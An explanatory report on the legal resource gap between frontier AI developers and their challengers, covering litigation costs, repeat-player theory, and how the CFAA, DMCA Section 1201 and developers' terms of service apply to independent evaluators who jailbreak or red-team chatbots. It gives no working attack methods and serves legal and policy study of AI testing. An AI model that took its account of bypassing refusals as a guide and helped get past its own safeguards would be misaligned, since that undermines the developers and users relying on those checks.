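# Unequal legal resources between large AI developers and the auditors, researchers, startups and creators who challenge them

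## How do unequal legal resources change who can enforce a claim?

Unequal legal resources are differences in money, lawyers and courtroom experience between the two sides of a dispute. In artificial intelligence (AI), the widest gap is between frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, and the people who test, criticize or compete with those models, or who wrote the books and articles used to train them. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). A novelist has the same legal right to sue as Google, but that right is of little use to someone who cannot pay to enforce it, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to respect it.

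US copyright suits over generative AI were approaching 100 by mid-2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Trends in U.S. Intellectual Property Litigation* (2026). AI developers and their challengers can also go to court over many other issues.

| Party | What it might claim | What it might have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Breach of its terms of service (the contract a user accepts), unauthorized access to its systems, theft of trade secrets | Copyright, consumer, competition and safety claims |
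| Auditor: an outside body that examines a developer or its models under an agreement or a legal duty | Unpaid fees, or access that the contract promised | Breach of confidentiality, careless work |
| Independent evaluator: someone outside the developer who tests a model, with or without permission | Little, unless a contract or statute grants access | Breach of terms of service, unauthorized access, bypassing technical locks |
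| Startup | Trademark or patent infringement, theft of trade secrets, unfair competition | The same claims, brought by the developer |
| Creator, such as an author, artist or publisher | Copyright infringement | Seldom a suit, but sometimes the developer's legal costs after a loss |
| Advocacy group | Breach of charity, consumer or safety law, if it has standing (the kind of injury that entitles a claimant to sue) | Defamation claims, and demands for its documents in other people's lawsuits |

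### From complaint to appeal

A US civil suit starts with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's facts and legal claims. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every fact in the complaint is true. If the judge disagrees, the case moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and from outsiders. Outsiders receive these demands as legally binding subpoenas, as several nonprofits did from OpenAI in a lawsuit to which they were not parties. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. Whatever remains goes to trial, and the loser can appeal.

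Discovery and trial were the most expensive stages in every type of civil case that the National Center for State Courts modeled, according to IAALS's *Study on Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (2013). The model used the hours that lawyers spend on each task and the rates they charge. *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010), a Federal Judicial Center report based on a survey of lawyers in federal cases that ended in late 2008, found that costs rose for both sides with the sum at stake, the length of the case, a trial, and requests for electronic records from both parties. Suits against AI developers tend to involve large sums and many electronic records.

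The most recent detailed prices come from the American Intellectual Property Law Association, whose members estimate what a suit costs at each stage. These are the medians for 2024 in AIPLA's *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025):

| Amount at risk | Copyright, to the end of discovery and motions | Copyright, through trial and any appeal | Trade secrets, to the end of discovery and motions | Trade secrets, through trial and any appeal |
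|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | $105,000 | $125,000 | $112,500 | $275,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $250,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 | $925,000 |
| $10 million to $25 million | $350,000 | $450,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| $25 million or more | $325,000 | $600,000 | $2.5 million | $3 million |

In a mid-sized copyright case, about 70% of the money is spent before the trial begins. The figures are rough. About 34 lawyers answered the copyright questions and 12 answered those on trade secrets, and the medians vary widely. For the largest copyright cases, the median full cost was $6.75 million in the 2020 figures, $1.35 million in 2022 and $600,000 in 2024. Each estimate also covers a single copyright or secret, whereas a suit over training data can involve thousands of works, so suing a frontier developer is likely to cost more.

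Lawyers' rates account for much of the expense. Respondents to AIPLA's survey charged an average of $525 an hour in 2024, a quarter more than in 2022, and those at firms with at least 100 intellectual-property specialists charged $797. At the average rate, $400,000 buys about 760 hours, or seven months of one lawyer's billed time.

### What a claim is worth

A plaintiff can ask for damages, money to compensate for the harm, or for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Where losses are hard to prove, some laws offer statutory damages, an amount within a range set by law. In US copyright law, the range is $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

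Whether a claim for money is worth bringing depends on the chance of winning (p), the damages (D), the plaintiff's legal costs (C), the defendant's legal costs (K) and the rule on who pays each side's costs. In an invented example where p = 0.6, D = $150,000, C = $400,000 and K = $4 million, the expected award, pD, is $90,000.

| Who pays the lawyers | Expected value of suing | Result |
|---|---|---|
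| Each side pays its own | pD − C | −$310,000 |
| The loser pays both sides | pD − (1−p)(C+K) | −$1.67 million |
| Each side pays its own, except that a losing defendant also pays the plaintiff's | pD − (1−p)C | −$70,000 |

Under the first rule, which is the usual one in the United States, this plaintiff would lose money even if victory were certain, because $150,000 does not cover a $400,000 bill. The invented bill is high for a claim of that size, but at AIPLA's median cost of $125,000 for a small copyright case, the plaintiff would still lose $35,000 on average. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* discusses such claims as "negative value suits".

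Fee-shifting rules make one side pay the other's legal costs. England generally makes the loser pay, though winners rarely recover everything. Under that rule, the invented plaintiff would face a 40% chance of a $4.4 million bill, and would do better than under the American rule only if the chance of winning were above 91%. The rule is so dangerous for this plaintiff because the defendant spends more. If both sides spent $400,000, the threshold would be 50%. One-way fee shifting, which some American statutes provide in practice, removes that danger and makes the claim profitable if the chance of winning is above 73%.

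The American formula leaves out the defendant's legal costs (K), but a rich defendant's spending still affects the plaintiff. Every motion the defendant files takes up hours of the plaintiff's lawyers' time, which raises the plaintiff's costs (C), and better defense lawyers may lower the plaintiff's chance of winning (p).

No one can estimate a claim's chance of success very well. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast the outcomes of 102,721 US civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022, using the court record available while each case was pending. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases (counting procedural dismissals as losses), settled 34% and won 22%. The forecasts were right 61% of the time. Intellectual-property disputes and cases with corporate parties were among the least predictable, and for unpredictable cases, more information about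 the facts, the judge and the lawyers did little to improve the forecasts.

Pooling claims changes the result. In a class action, one lawsuit covers many people's claims if a judge first agrees that they are alike enough to decide together. A hundred of the invented claims add up to $15 million. With the same 60% chance of winning and a joint cost of $2 million, the suit has an expected value of $7 million under the American rule. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the expected value would still be $6.6 million.

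A claimant still has a 40% chance of getting nothing, and lawyers often carry that risk through a contingency fee, a share of the award that they receive only if the client wins. If the share is a third, the lawyers can expect $3 million for $2 million of work in the pooled case, but only $30,000 for $400,000 of work in the single case, so they will turn the single case down.

A defendant's wealth helps plaintiffs whose lawyers work for a share of the award, because those lawyers want an opponent that can pay. Frontier developers can, as the authors who settled their class action against Anthropic found. A nearly bankrupt startup that had copied the same books would be a much less attractive target. Federal class action filings overall rose from 7,069 in 2016 to 12,284 in 2025, according to Lex Machina's *Class Action Litigation Report* (2026). Companies with substantial claims also pool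 them. Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom* (2025) quotes the law firm Debevoise on plaintiffs who join forces against AI developers, partly to manage the cost of discovery.

Contingency fees do much less for an evaluator who wants access to a model, or an advocacy group that wants an injunction, because a court order of this kind produces no money to share with a lawyer. They do nothing for a defendant. Under the American rule, someone who fights a claim can expect to pay pD plus the cost of the defense. Even if the claim is hopeless and p is zero, the defendant still pays for the defense. A researcher who would need $400,000 to defeat a baseless suit therefore saves money by accepting any demand that costs less than that. Instead of money, the developer can ask the researcher to stop testing or to withdraw a report, and much of the loss then falls on people who would have read it.

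### Repeat players

Spending $4 million to defeat a $150,000 claim can make sense if the result might influence later cases. This point is part of the standard account of inequality in litigation, which the legal scholar Marc Galanter set out in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He divided litigants into "repeat players", who expect many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run, and "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. A one-shotter's claim is often either so large that losing it would be ruinous or so small that enforcing it costs more than it brings in.

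Galanter listed nine advantages that repeat players, who litigate often, have over one-shotters, who rarely do. Some come from experience. Repeat players can anticipate disputes and write the form contract beforehand, as AI developers do with their terms of service. They have specialists at hand, so each new case costs little to start, and they get to know court officials. Because they expect to litigate again, they must also maintain a reputation for carrying out their threats, which makes those threats believable. They can accept an occasional bad loss for better results on average, while a one-shotter has to guard against a disastrous loss.

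The remaining advantages concern the rules themselves. Repeat players can lobby for favorable laws, and they can shape precedent by settling the cases they expect to lose and fighting the ones they expect to win. A one-shotter will usually give up the chance of a good precedent for a decent payment. In an example Galanter took from Stewart Macaulay's study of car manufacturers and their dealers, a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. Over time, precedents come to favor the repeat player even if every judge is impartial. Repeat players also learn from experience which rules will make a difference in daily practice, and they have the money to see that those rules are followed.

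Galanter's theory leaves weaker parties some ways to compete. He did not equate repeat players with the rich, and he treated repeat players and one-shotters as ends of a scale. A trade union or a civil rights organization can become a repeat player on behalf of people who would otherwise be one-shotters. A class action raises the stakes until the defendant can no longer risk losing one case to do better over many. Even a network through which one-shotters share information gives a large opponent a reason to care about its reputation among them, and AI developers have much to lose because they need customers and recruits. Unlike repeat players, one-shotters can also fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisal, because they have no future dealings to protect. An evaluator lacks this freedom if it needs the developer's cooperation for the next test.

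### Do stronger parties win more often?

Galanter called his argument speculative, and later researchers tested it by counting wins. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) used a sample of 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Those courts upheld the lower court's decision about 60% of the time, so whoever appealed was likely to lose. To correct for this, the researchers took each group's success rate when it appealed and subtracted its opponents' success rate when they appealed against it. City and state governments had a net advantage of 11.8 percentage points and business organizations had one of 3.1, while individuals had a net disadvantage of 1.5 points and small-business owners had one of 5.4.

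Some of the direct match-ups are more relevant to AI disputes. Business organizations and individuals won almost equally often when they appealed against each other, with organizations winning 39.1% of their appeals and individuals 37.3% of theirs. Against small proprietors, organizations won 47.8% of their appeals, while the proprietors won 31.5% of theirs. This is the closest match in the data to a startup facing a large developer, but it is based on fewer than 250 cases.

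Federal appeals courts show a wider gap. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) sampled published decisions from 1925 to 1988 and found that repeat players with strong organizations were much more likely to win than one-time litigants with fewer resources. The advantage held steady through liberal and conservative periods and after controlling for the judges' ideology. An earlier study by Songer and Sheehan, limited to three circuits in 1986, had put businesses nearly 20 points ahead of individuals and more than 40 behind the federal government. Lawyers account for part of the difference. *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and Bowie, 2016) combined case data with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges and found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently add to their success.

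Litigants with more resources or experience do not have an advantage in every court. Sheehan and colleagues' *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (1992) compared ten kinds of litigant before the US Supreme Court and found no consistent advantage for those with greater resources. Large businesses had a net disadvantage of 19.3 points, slightly worse than individuals, and results followed the justices' ideology more closely than the parties' resources. In Russia, *Whither repeat players?* (2023) covered 9.8 million commercial disputes and found that frequent litigants won less often. Many of them were in court so often because they treated their partners unfairly and kept getting sued. An AI developer facing dozens of suits therefore has experience of litigation, but that does not necessarily make it more likely to win.

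All the American studies infer wealth from the type of party, since court opinions rarely mention anyone's finances. They also cover only appeals that ended in a decision. If repeat players settle the cases they expect to lose, as Galanter predicted, their win rate in the remaining cases overstates how strong their legal position is. Selection can also hide an advantage. In the best-known economic model of how cases are selected for trial, which Lera and colleagues review, parties settle when they agree on the likely result, so the cases that reach trial are mostly close and can split fairly evenly however unequal the parties are. The samples also omit people who had no reason to sue, such as the holder of the hypothetical $150,000 claim.

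## What laws could a developer use against someone who tests its model without permission?

Even a hopeless suit costs money to defend, so anyone who tests a model without permission needs to know how strong the developer's claims would be and how early a judge could dismiss them. Suppose a researcher opens an account with a public chatbot, sends it prompts to see whether it will produce outputs its developer forbids, and publishes a summary of the results. The developer's simplest claim would be breach of contract, because terms of service often restrict this kind of testing. Two federal statutes are more frightening because violating them can also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes access to a computer without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

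### Authorization under the CFAA

The CFAA dates from 1984 and at first covered only a narrow set of intrusions (Albert and Grimmelmann, 2023, *Do the Right Thing*). Today it also allows civil suits. To win such a suit against a researcher, a developer would usually have to prove that the researcher intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, obtained information as a result, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and reading something on a screen counts as obtaining it. The dispute would therefore be over authorization and loss.

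For years, many courts held that users of a website exceeded their authorized access if they did anything the site's owner had forbidden. This reading allowed an anti-hacking law to be used in civil suits against people who broke a website's terms of service, a use that *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls "a second career" for the law.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a license plate in exchange for money, which his department's policy forbade. The justices held, six to three, that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason for the search. The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. A user exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from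 parts of a computer that are off limits to that user, such as particular files, folders or databases.

This helps the researcher, who has a valid account and has at most used it for a forbidden purpose. But the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* explains that the decision did not fully settle the disagreement among the lower courts. In a footnote, the justices declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether contracts and policies count too. A developer could still argue that its terms bar people who test its model from accessing some or all of it.

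Many scholars want a purely technical test. Kerr (2016), a law professor, proposed that access should count as trespass only if someone gets past an authentication requirement, such as a password. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, partly adopted a technical test in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* in 2019. According to Sacharoff, the court found that hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by copying millions of public profiles against LinkedIn's wishes, because no password protected them. The court reached the same result in 2022, after *Van Buren*. Its rulings are especially important because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California.

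The same court gives much less protection to people who continue after a company tells them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a startup kept collecting data from Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it by letter to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The Ninth Circuit said that breaking terms of service is not enough for a CFAA violation, but held that Power Ventures had no authorization once Facebook revoked it. By this reasoning, a researcher who opens a second account after the developer closes the first is at greater legal risk than one who has never heard from the developer.

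### Sandvig v. Barr

*Sandvig v. Barr* is the closest precedent for tests of a system's social effects. In 2016, four academics and a media company, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, sued the Justice Department before anyone had threatened to prosecute them. Two of the academics, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms forbade false profiles. A federal judge in Washington ruled in March 2020 that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under it.

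The researchers got the answer they wanted after almost four years, with lawyers who worked for free. Because the judge decided the case by interpreting the statute, he did not rule on whether the First Amendment protects such tests. A trial court's decision does not bind other judges. The websites were also not parties to the case, so they could still sue for breach of contract.

### Is an adversarial prompt unauthorized access?

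Before chatbots became popular, scholars were already asking how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to attacks on machine learning. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) concluded that the act plausibly covers some attacks, depending on how courts read it. Tampering with a model while someone downloads it looks like ordinary hacking, but the analysis was harder for systems with an open-ended purpose, like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from what users told it. A company that invites the public to type anything has trouble arguing that a particular message was unauthorized access.

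*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that, under a narrow reading of the act, a violation would require a user with access to only certain information in a system to get around a technical barrier and reach more. A developer could argue that bypassing a chatbot's refusal fits this pattern. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* gives the example of a model that normally refuses to help with cyberattacks. Under this theory, a user who overcomes the refusal has gained unauthorized access to the part of the model that can help.

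The problem with this theory is that a model has no off-limits part in the sense *Van Buren* requires. The prompt goes to the same model, through the same account, as every other prompt, and the model generates a new answer. No file or folder was closed to the user. The paper's own position is that "only hacking to obtain access you don't have triggers the CFAA", and that whether a site charges for access makes no difference.

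The unauthorized-access theory is stronger if the prompt retrieves something that the system stores but keeps from the user, such as another customer's conversation or a document on a connected server. A test for forbidden outputs and a test for data leaks could have different legal results even if they use similar prompts. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Kumar, 2024) examined the question after 23 AI experts had complained that legal uncertainty was hindering independent testing. Courts have still not settled it.

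Another part of the CFAA covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending code or commands. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Corrupting a model's training data might qualify. A prompt that changes only the answer in the researcher's own conversation does not change the model for other users.

### The $5,000 threshold

Most civil suits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require a loss of at least $5,000, which a large company can easily reach. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, so an engineer who costs $100 an hour would reach the minimum in 50 hours of investigation. Defendants can cite *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court said that the definition of loss focuses on technological harms such as corrupted files. Getting a chatbot to answer a question it should have refused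 causes no harm of this sort.

The developer may also spend money fixing the vulnerability that the researcher disclosed. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines whether this cost counts as loss under the CFAA. If it did, the most useful findings would create the largest liability, because serious flaws cost more to fix. The better argument is that it does not count, because the flaw existed before the researcher found it and the developer would have had to pay for the repair anyway.

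Whether the developer suffered a loss is a question of fact, so a researcher who argues that it didn't may have to pay for discovery before winning. Authorization is a better ground for early dismissal, because the two sides will usually agree on what the researcher did.

All fifty states have laws against unauthorized access to computers, as Kerr notes, and some are broader than the CFAA. California's applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes, copies or uses data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that this offense can apply even when the access was authorized, which removes the defense that *Van Buren* provides under federal law. California's law also has no $5,000 minimum, and courts may award legal fees.

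### Bypassing a lock under Section 1201

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 to stop people from breaking the encryption on films and music. To use it against the researcher, a developer would have to show that the researcher bypassed a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, without the copyright owner's permission. The statute's examples of bypassing include decrypting an encrypted work and disabling a lock. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person needs to apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, to get to the work. A password fits that description well.

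It is hard to say which copyrighted work a chatbot's refusals protect. The model's code is copyrighted, but it stays on the developer's servers, where the researcher never sees it. The chatbot's answers are poor candidates because US copyright generally does not cover text that a machine wrote without human authorship. A developer could say that the refusals protect the books and articles it used to train the model, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that the developer would then be admitting that its model stores copyrighted material, which would hurt its defense against the authors and publishers suing it.

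Researchers still worry about Section 1201 because of its remedies. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving any loss. If a court counted every prompt as a separate act, an automated test with 10,000 prompts would lead to damages of at least $2 million. The court may also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which gives a researcher with a good defense some chance of recovering its cost. The CFAA does not offer that chance.

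Companies are still finding new uses for anti-circumvention law. Reddit has sued SerpApi, which collects search results automatically, and the AI search company Perplexity. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that the suit threatens researchers and journalists who need automated tools to study what people post online. The dispute is more relevant to an evaluator who collects data from a developer's website by getting past a system that blocks automated visitors than to one who types prompts into a chatbot.

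### The petition for an AI research exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses of copyrighted works from Section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already protects good-faith security research on computer programs. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new one that would let researchers bypass technical measures on generative AI models to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). By the end of the proceeding, the request had grown to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems in general.

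The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists nine panelists who debated the request in April 2024. The supporters included HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside security testers; the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group; and Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The opponents were film, music and video game associations, the organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and an association of app makers. No frontier developer sent a representative under its own name.

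The copyright owners worried that AI research could become an excuse for gaining access to their works. A commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, warned that the exemption would give researchers "an unprecedented level of access to copyrighted materials". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It said it would support an exemption for AI modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

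The Librarian refused the petition in October 2024 on the advice of the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who found that the harms supporters described came from companies' control over their own platforms. A developer can close a researcher's account with or without Section 1201, and an exemption would not reopen it. The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the telecommunications agency tends to consider policy, while her office must consider what the statute allows it to do. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's full recommendation, adds that Congress or other agencies may take up issues the procedure cannot resolve.

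The refusal to grant an exemption still helped researchers. The Register concluded that some of the most common testing methods need no exemption because the law does not forbid them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, using prompts to get around a model's guardrails does not by itself violate Section 1201, and neither does opening a new account after the developer has closed an old one. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also says that the decision lowered researchers' legal risk but did not fully protect them.

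A court would probably take the Register's view seriously but does not have to follow it. The view also applies only to Section 1201, so the Register's statement about new accounts is no defense to a CFAA claim based on *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's wrongdoing was returning after a ban.

The next round of exemptions is under way. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Copyright Office had received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions by August 2026 and grouped them into ten classes. He names classes covering captions, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes petitions for replacement copies of films and shows. Neither source mentions a new petition on AI research, but neither lists all ten classes, so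 it is unconfirmed whether anyone has renewed the request that failed in 2024.

The exemption for good-faith security research is safer because the Register intends to renew it, and renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Register also plans to renew the exemptions for text and data mining by academic researchers at nonprofit institutions. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming that those researchers may bypass locks to compile training data for AI models. Academics may thus have clearer permission to bypass locks for training a model than for studying one.

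Supporters of the ten classes have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027 to reply, and final comments are due by March 22. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, describes how dozens of organizations spent thousands of hours on the previous round to get permission for uses that copyright law already treats as fair. Because every exemption expires, public interest groups have to keep returning, while a trade association can pay the same specialists to oppose them each time. This resembles Galanter's account of repeat players, except that here both sides are repeat players and the trade associations can more easily afford to keep taking part.

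### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA even if the developer does not want to sue. In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Much of this definition comes from the copyright exemption for security research. The policy also says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a prosecution. It gives the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, which the *Sandvig* researchers had wanted to do.

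AI evaluators look for more than security flaws. A prompt that exposes another user's data reveals a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. A chatbot that recommends lower salaries for women, or writes instructions for making a weapon, may be secure and still harmful. Prosecutors could read "safety" broadly, but the charging policy's definition requires the work to be about a security flaw. In 2024, the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote a letter supporting the petition for an AI exemption and arguing that research on harmful outputs deserved similar protection. The letter did not change the charging policy.

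The policy instructs federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right they could enforce in court, and a later administration can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or companies, so a developer can bring a civil claim over research that the Justice Department would not prosecute.

### Where this leaves the researcher

For the researcher who tested a public chatbot for forbidden outputs and published a summary, the claims look like this:

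| Claim | Strength on these facts | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, unauthorized access | Weak: the account was valid, and the prompts reached no closed area | Returning after a ban, using someone else's login, or retrieving stored private data |
| CFAA, damage | Very weak: the model works as before | Corrupting data or disrupting the service for other users |
| California's computer crime law | Open: it may cover using data without permission, even with a valid account | A clear written warning that the developer forbids the test |
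| Section 1201 | Weak: prompts alone do not bypass a lock on a copyrighted work, in the Register's view | Breaking encryption to copy the model or its code |
| Breach of contract | Possibly strong, depending on the terms | Evidence that the test caused a measurable loss |

Publishing only a summary helps because it gives readers the finding without distributing private data or a working attack method. But it does not change whether the testing was authorized, which depends on how the researcher obtained the outputs.

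No frontier developer is publicly known to have sued a good-faith evaluator under the CFAA or Section 1201 for testing a model. OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT, but it did so in its defense to the newspaper's copyright suit. The nearest example is X Corp.'s 2023 suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had studied posts on X. The suit included a CFAA claim, but it concerned a social network, and X Corp. did not become part of the AI company xAI until 2025.

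The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that researchers are safe. Researchers may have given up after a threatening letter or never started testing. Developers may also seldom need to sue, because they can close a researcher's account in seconds without proving any loss, which leaves the researcher to decide whether to go to court.

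## What do terms of service forbid, and how are they enforced against evaluators?

A developer that objects to a test can use its terms of service to sue the researcher for breach of contract, or to end the contract by closing the account. The terms define what counts as a breach and limit what the researcher can do afterwards.

### Safeguards and competing models

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, forbid ChatGPT users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid bypassing "any of our systems or protective measures". None of these documents makes an exception for research. Red teamers look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, so their ordinary work breaks these contracts.

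Google and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) exempt testers they have approved. Google's general terms, as revised in May 2024, ban jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) except in Google's safety and bug-testing programs. xAI's acceptable use policy had a similar exception in 2025 for its official red team and others with its permission. Meta's 2024 rules for Llama 3.2, a model that anyone could download, ban circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

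| Developer | Bans bypassing safeguards? | Bans building competing models? | When it can end access | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with exceptions in its business terms | If it decides that the user broke its rules or could cause harm | Arbitration with a 30-day opt-out, no class actions, San Francisco courts for the rest |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and other competing products too | If it believes that the user broke its terms; it can also end a subscription for any other reason | San Francisco courts, no arbitration clause or class waiver |
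| Google | Yes, outside its own testing programs | Yes, for models trained on Gemini's answers | If the user breaks its rules | Local law for European consumers |
| Meta (Llama 3.2) | Yes | No, but a model trained on Llama's output must carry its name | If the user breaks the license, though downloaded copies keep working | California courts |
| SpaceX's AI business | Yes, except for testers it approves | Yes | If the user breaks its rules | Texas |

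Anthropic makes exceptions for research elsewhere in its rules. In November 2026 it began to ban sustained cruelty toward its models, with an exemption for "model testing and research", quoted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). The usage policy in force in mid-2026 also allowed customers to use Claude for security research on systems they owned or had permission to test, but testing Claude itself would still have required Anthropic's permission.

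Developers can also use their bans on competing models against research. An evaluator might train a small model on a chatbot's answers to study how the chatbot works, or to detect harmful answers automatically. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow some models that sort or classify data, but its consumer terms contain no such exception. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, AI companies have threatened researchers whose published results they disliked, claiming that the researchers had broken the terms by distilling their models (training another model on their output).

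### Publishing benchmarks

Some software companies forbid customers from publishing performance tests. Lawyers call this ban a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt. Oracle added one to its license in response to his tests in the early 1980s, which made its database look slow. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not contain a DeWitt clause.

Other clauses make benchmarking harder. OpenAI forbids users from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic forbade automated access except through an API key, which lets a customer's software send prompts directly to the model. A benchmark with thousands of questions therefore has to run through the companies' business services, which have their own contracts. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for businesses bans bypassing safety mitigations, so a benchmark that includes jailbreaks breaches that contract too.

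Anthropic's consumer terms go further and forbid any use that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a test that makes Claude look bad. The Consumer Review Fairness Act, a 2016 federal law, would limit that reading because it voids terms in standard contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. But the act would not protect an evaluator if the developer objected to jailbreaking the model rather than to publishing the results.

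A developer can also change the rules during a study. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found that 88% expressly let the provider, but not the user, change the terms. More than half allowed changes without meaningful notice. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users, which is enough time to stop a test but perhaps not to redesign a project that a funder has already approved.

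### Where a dispute would go

OpenAI's users must take most claims to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. This has some advantages for a person without a lawyer, since hearings take place by video if possible and OpenAI promises not to ask for its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. But users cannot join a class action, which prevents them from pooling small claims.

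The claims are small partly because the contracts limit them. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Anthropic's cap works the same way but counts only the previous six months. Unless a court refused to apply the cap, a researcher who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, and $240 pays for 27 minutes of a lawyer's time at the average rate in AIPLA's survey.

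The exceptions to arbitration are more useful to the developer than to the user. OpenAI's terms let either side ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". A researcher is unlikely to need such an order, but OpenAI might seek one over a jailbreak. A researcher's complaint about a closed account would go to arbitration or a small claims court.

Anthropic's terms send all disputes to court, but users agree in advance not to oppose an injunction if they break the rules on using the service. They also agree that Anthropic need not prove damage or post a bond. A party seeking an injunction must normally show that it would suffer harm that money cannot repair. Judges can still require that proof despite the contract, but a researcher would have to pay a lawyer to argue for it.

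Of the contracts for the 86 AI tools that Newman and Sawicki studied, 55% had an arbitration clause and 51% had a ban on class actions. AI companies use these terms less than other companies do, since an earlier study of online contracts in many industries found rates of 66% and 65%. Four-fifths of the AI contracts specified where disputes would be heard, usually in California.

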